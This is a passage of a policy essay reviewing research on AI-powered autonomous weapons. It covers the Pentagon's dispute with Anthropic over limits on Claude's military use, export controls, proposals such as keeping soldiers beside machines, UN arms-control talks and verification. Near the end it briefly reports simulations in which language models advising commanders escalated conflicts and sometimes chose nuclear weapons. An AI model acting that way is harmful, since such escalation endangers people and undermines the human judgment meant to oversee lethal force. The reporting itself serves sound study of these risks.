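*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* also predicts "pressure and incentives" for AI companies to take on defence work. The clearest test so far is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

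In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals ruling.

Trump and Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, telling every federal agency to stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a designation normally addresses dangers like spying or sabotage, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United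 States Department of War* explains. Yet the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The dispute was therefore at least as much about who sets the limits on Claude's use as about any planned weapon.

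Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. It won in California, where the judge called the government's evidence "slim" and ruled that the measures were unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

But the government won the case in Washington. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing "an active military conflict". At a hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday, but her two colleagues outvoted her on 25 September. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility and that he had stayed within the law.

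On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

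This dispute is strong evidence for the predicted pressure on companies. Autonomous warfare was one of the two disputed uses, and Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The case is much weaker evidence for the predicted restrictions on research. The government tried to control its own use of a finished product, but didn't stop Anthropic from publishing papers or hiring foreign scientists. The ban on surveillance, the other disputed use, might have caused the same conflict on its own.

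### Are autonomous weapons the reason?

Governments have other reasons to restrict AI. They worry that the most capable general-purpose models could help people carry out cyberattacks, and they want their own companies to win a valuable market. If these motives matter more than military demand, AI research could become less open even if no army ever relied on autonomous weapons.

The timing supports this rival explanation. The US visa ban dates from 2020 and the main chip controls from 2022, when, according to the paper, no country's defence yet depended on autonomous weapons. Governments may have acted in anticipation, but in that case the restrictions are evidence of what officials expected, not of effects the weapons had already had.

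The choice of targets also suggests that drones were not the main concern. The United States restricted powerful data-centre chips and exempted most others, whereas a government worried mainly about drones would restrict small chips, robotics research and aerial images. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said they set the 2023 thresholds because chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI models. The short-lived control on model weights also applied to advanced models, which are far too large for most drones. Commercial motives evidently outweighed military caution when Trump agreed to H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue.

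Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to proposals by leading AI researchers for strict regulation or security clearances, and cite Yoshua Bengio's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. But even these proposals came largely from people worried about something other than military demand. Bengio was concerned with the dangers of increasingly powerful AI in general.

Autonomous weapons still partly explain the restrictions. When the Commerce Department announced the chip controls in October 2022, it listed China's autonomous military systems among the uses it wanted to hinder, alongside weapons of mass destruction, military planning and human-rights abuses. The US government has also blacklisted several leading Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. Military rivalry clearly drives some of the restrictions, but officials are responding to every potential military use of AI, from codebreaking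 to logistics, and not only to robots that replace soldiers.

The two explanations may become harder to separate. The Pentagon was already using a frontier model in military operations when its dispute with Anthropic began. If armies build more of their weapons and command systems around such models, restrictions on frontier AI will also restrict weapons technology and affect civilian researchers who work on the same models.

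## What does the paper recommend, and how have others responded?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues oppose restrictions on basic AI research, so most of their recommendations concern how armies use autonomous weapons and how much armies disclose about them. Their central recommendation is that governments keep sending soldiers into danger.

### Keeping soldiers on the battlefield

Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a ban on human-independent use, under which no army would send autonomous weapons into combat without "a meaningful human battlefield presence alongside them". The soldiers could fight in teams with the machines or carry out separate operations in the same area. The ban is meant to keep attacking politically difficult. They also think soldiers on the ground can signal a commitment to the rules of war and make an occupation more humane.

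The ban would bar weapons makers from developing systems for places with no friendly people in them, and governments from fielding combat formations made up entirely of machines.

The request that AI researchers keep large pretrained models out of weapons serves the same goal, because these general-purpose models would help robots fight alone. The paper also argues, in terms that might appeal to armies, that specialised models are less risky to buy because they are easier to perfect and fit better into existing command systems.

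The paper also suggests strong human-in-the-loop requirements, but these do less for its central goal, because an operator can approve every shot from another continent. Requiring approval keeps people near the fighting only if jamming or distance forces operators to stay close to their machines.

### Would the rule keep war costly?

The rule would require a government to accept preventable deaths among its own soldiers so that it will be less willing to fight. Much of the benefit would go to people in other countries who would otherwise be invaded. The authors call the wish to reduce casualties "reasonable in isolation", but they don't explain how a government could defend the rule to the families of soldiers who died because of it.

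The rule's effect also depends on how many soldiers count as a meaningful presence, which the paper doesn't specify. Suppose a country would normally invade with 50,000 soldiers and lose 2% of them, or 1,000 people. If machines do most of the fighting and only 5,000 soldiers go along, the same loss rate means 100 deaths. The invader has arguably followed the rule and still avoided 90% of the deaths that were supposed to deter it. Restoring the full deterrent would require limiting how many soldiers machines may replace, which would remove much of the reason for buying the machines.

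In other cases the rule is too strict. No friendly soldiers accompany a Harpy hunting for radars deep in enemy territory or a robot submarine laying mines off an enemy coast. Taken literally, the rule would forbid missions that armies have planned for since the 1980s.

The rule would also apply to defenders, although the argument for it is about offensive wars. Ukraine, for example, would have to put some of its scarce infantry back beside its ground robots. A rule that covered only attacks on another country's territory would fit the argument better, but governments would then argue about whose territory it was, as Russia and Ukraine do now.

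The rule could even make clashes between rivals of similar strength more dangerous. Putting people beside the machines gives a government more reason to hesitate before sending them, but it also means that an attack on the machines may kill someone. In Lin-Greenberg's wargame, military officers proposed strikes after losing an aircraft's crew but not after losing a drone. The paper's summary table partly avoids this problem. It recommends human presence as the remedy for aggression by major powers, and for rivals of similar strength it recommends that countries disclose their weapons' broad capabilities and where they deploy them. The text, however, proposes the rule as a way to reduce the risk of conflict in general.

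The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command may show how far armies are from accepting such a rule. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command wouldn't break the rule just by existing, since it could mix soldiers and machines.

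### Autonomy levels and public reporting

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want policy experts to agree on levels of autonomy and on the level at which a weapon needs regulation. Clear levels would make rivals less likely to fear the worst about each other's weapons and start an arms race. They want governments to set the level for regulation before any weapon reaches it, because it is much harder to take autonomy away from a weapon that an army already uses.

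One difficulty is that the same weapon can operate at several levels of autonomy. A loitering munition may wait for human approval on one mission and attack without it on the next. An inspector could establish what the weapon can do, but not which setting its crew will choose in combat.

Public reporting would help with that, and with the fear that robot wars will be easier to hide, especially since a secret weapons programme would need fewer insiders who might talk. The paper therefore recommends detailed reports on what the weapons can do, where armies use them and how well they perform. Independent watchdogs and journalists would have guaranteed access, and some observers would sit in the command centres.

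Armies might benefit too, because leaders who never hear an outside assessment may overestimate a new weapon. But the enemy can learn how to defeat a drone from a frank report on how it failed. Delaying publication would reduce that risk, though in a war that lasts for years the reports might arrive too late to affect the fighting.

### Military money at universities

Many universities require ethics training and administrative review when researchers take money from industry, partly to prevent companies from biasing the results. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want similar scrutiny for military money. They are concerned about projects that quickly lead to deadlier weapons, but they don't ask universities to refuse military funding, since much defence-funded research has little to do with combat.

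They call this reform "simple to implement", and the administrative part probably is. But a review that looks only for bias could easily approve a military project. A drug company may want a study to reach a particular conclusion, whereas an army that pays for better target recognition wants the research to be accurate. To stop the project, a university would need rules about which purposes are acceptable, and its researchers are likely to disagree about those.

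The authors ask universities and companies to set and publish such rules. They also give examples of researchers influencing institutions. In 2018, AI researchers from 30 countries signed a letter protesting a new department at KAIST, a South Korean university, that combined academic and military research. The same year, Google cancelled a Pentagon contract after its employees protested.

But in their 2025 follow-up, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that public declarations of such limits were once common and that many institutions have quietly moved away from them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that keeping such limits can be expensive.

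### Why not ban the weapons?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally like an international ban on any weapon that makes a lethal decision without direct human involvement at the moment of firing. They don't rely on one because such weapons were already in use in Ukraine and elsewhere, and the major military powers had committed to the technology.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty anyway, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants legally binding rules. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, called letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions "a moral red line" and said better technology can't solve the problem, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). She also said that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. Hinds was talking about UN negotiations, not replying to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, but her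 argument applies to their position. If it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, the fact that some armies already do it is a poor reason to give up on a ban.

Campaigners also have grounds to dispute that it's too late. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they say that armed drones have struck targets independently only in select cases and that armies haven't adopted them widely. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that the weapons are likely to spread to criminals and other armed groups because they are easy to buy or build. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect the weapons to spread, but they conclude that restricting the underlying technology is futile, while Hehir sees the likely spread as a reason to hurry.

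Even a successful ban of this kind would not solve the main problem the paper raises. If a country invaded with remotely controlled robots, people would make the decisions to kill, as the Red Cross wants, but none of the invader's soldiers would be in danger. A robot that chose its own targets while advancing beside infantry would comply with the rule on human presence but still do what the Red Cross wants banned.

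#### What happened in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that could lead to international rules, according to The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

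At the convention's review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. By midweek, 98 countries supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States instead proposed spending five years on optional guidelines.

Russia objected first to the agenda and then to the wording. Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International followed the drafts through the final night and describes the changes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about 2 a.m. the text still committed countries to "negotiate" an agreement that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 it committed them only to "elaborate" one and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Farge (2026) reports in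 *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that countries have until 2028 to produce the agreement and haven't settled whether it will be legally binding.

This result supports the authors' doubts about a ban that includes the major powers. It also makes their own international proposals look just as doubtful, because a worldwide ban on human-independent use would need the same governments to agree. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that countries should consider negotiating outside the UN framework. That would avoid the Russian veto, but a treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind two of the most important armies.

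### What if an enemy builds them anyway?

In a statement at the end of their paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues respond to the objection that countries need autonomous weapons to deter attack, and that discouraging their development is therefore unethical. They imagine an aggressive power that refuses all limits and whose machines, over years or decades, become impossible to stop with conventional forces, human-controlled weapons or the threat of nuclear retaliation. They concede that building fully autonomous weapons as a deterrent "may pragmatically become a necessity" in that case.

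They considered this far from certain, because no military yet depended on autonomous weapons and public opinion favoured regulation. They cited a 2020–2021 Ipsos survey in which about 61% of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons.

The concession is too narrow to answer the objection. A country can lose a war long before its enemy becomes unstoppable, and most countries have no nuclear weapons to fall back on. Waiting until the threat is certain is also risky, because a country needs time to develop weapons and train people to use them.

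A ban on using autonomous weapons independently of humans would at least let a country keep such weapons in reserve and threaten to use them if an enemy broke the ban first. But the paper also recommends that manufacturers not develop weapons for fighting without friendly people nearby, which would leave the country with none in reserve.

The authors maintain that their contribution doesn't depend on the answer to this objection. That's true of their warning, since robots that a country buys for defence could also make it more willing to attack. But their central remedy, a ban on human-independent use, does depend on the answer, because a government convinced by the objection has good reason to reject such a ban.

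### From human presence to testing

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan returned to the subject without Longpre at NeurIPS 2025, another major AI conference. Their new co-authors were Jean Dong of Harvard's Kennedy School and Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College.

The new paper is about "AI-LAWS", lethal weapon systems that depend on modern AI for targeting or for decisions about force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

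1. It needs machine learning to function, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places.
2. At least one capability that relies on machine learning helps to make decisions about lethal force or gives advice on them, with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises it.

Lavender counts under the paper's definition because it helps choose whom to attack, even though it fires nothing. The original Harpy doesn't, because the authors consider its simple tracking predictable. A self-driving supply truck would fail the second criterion even if it spared a driver from danger, and a remotely piloted bomber without machine learning would fail both. The definition suits concerns about unreliable AI, but it leaves out many of the machines that could make war easier to wage.

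The authors make five proposals:

1. **Nuclear weapons:** Ban AI from making launch decisions, even under human oversight, and either ban or tightly restrict its use for advice on nuclear strategy.
2. **Testing:** Develop international standards for checking how AI-LAWS behave, including in conditions that differ from their training.
3. **"AI generals":** Ban AI systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers.
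4. **Civilian AI:** Clarify when models, data centres and researchers become lawful military targets. The Geneva Conventions allow attacks on civilian objects that contribute effectively to military action, but it is unclear how this applies to AI that both civilians and armies use.
5. **Research institutions:** Have universities and companies publish their limits on military work, disclose military funding and protect students from being drawn into classified projects without their clear consent.

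The testing proposal is the biggest change from 2024. The authors ask whether a weapon works reliably instead of requiring soldiers on the battlefield, and they reject a single rule on human oversight for every system. For example, if an army has tested a targeting system only in temperate parts of Europe, nobody knows whether it will work in the tropics, even if it was trained on many landscapes. A voluntary group of countries would maintain the standards and update them as the technology changed, and each government would test its own weapons.

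That arrangement protects military secrets, but it also lets armies evaluate their own work. The authors suggest that the group could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they don't explain how it could do so if only a government's own staff handled the tests. The new proposals omit the 2024 demand for access by journalists and watchdogs, as well as the call to keep large pretrained models out of weapons. The authors now write that testing standards shouldn't restrict how developers build their models.

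Testing addresses a danger that the first paper mostly set aside by assuming the weapons would comply with basic military ethics. It could prevent some accidental clashes, such as one that starts when a border robot mistakes warning shots for an attack. But a robot that passes every test is also a better replacement for a soldier, and none of the five proposals would stop a country from invading with well-tested machines.

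The authors still oppose censorship of civilian AI research, want institutions to set public limits, and consider existing rules too vague, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, which the Pentagon can provide through testing, training and careful design without having a person approve each attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the directive required a new review after a "substantial" update to a model but didn't define "substantial".

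Its vocabulary was still causing problems a year later, when Noah Tan argued for revising it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Clearer definitions wouldn't restore the 2024 remedy, because a commander can exercise appropriate judgment over a force with no soldiers.

### Could anyone check that countries comply?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States call the 2024 paper a "crucial foundation" for AI researchers who want to understand their influence on military technology. They also credit it with "compelling evidence" that universities need safeguards, which is generous for a position paper with no data of its own. They don't examine its claim that sparing soldiers makes war more likely.

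Their main concern is verification. A Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show whether an AI model will behave dangerously in a crisis. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet provide evidence that every expert would accept.

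Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing such checks. Countries would need to agree on which model weights, code, training data and activity logs inspectors could see. They might also monitor the computing power that armies use to develop AI. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military AI than in AI generally, and they propose experiments to test this.

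It seems doubtful that monitoring large computers would work for small drones, because it could miss the small models they run. It might work better for the large language models that advise commanders. Fujimoto and Benz worry more about these models, and describe simulations in which they escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and occasionally chose to use nuclear weapons.

Fujimoto and Benz also discuss reasons to doubt arms control. Inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and some critics think that arms agreements make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no formal verification system, partly because so much biological research has both civilian and military uses, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to check. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026.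 Fujimoto and Benz reply that such obstacles make the risks more urgent. That may be true, but the weapons would still be hard to inspect.

The abandoned rule on human presence would be easier to verify. Checking whether soldiers accompany a force of robots doesn't require access to anyone's software, and the opposing army could often see whether the soldiers were there.
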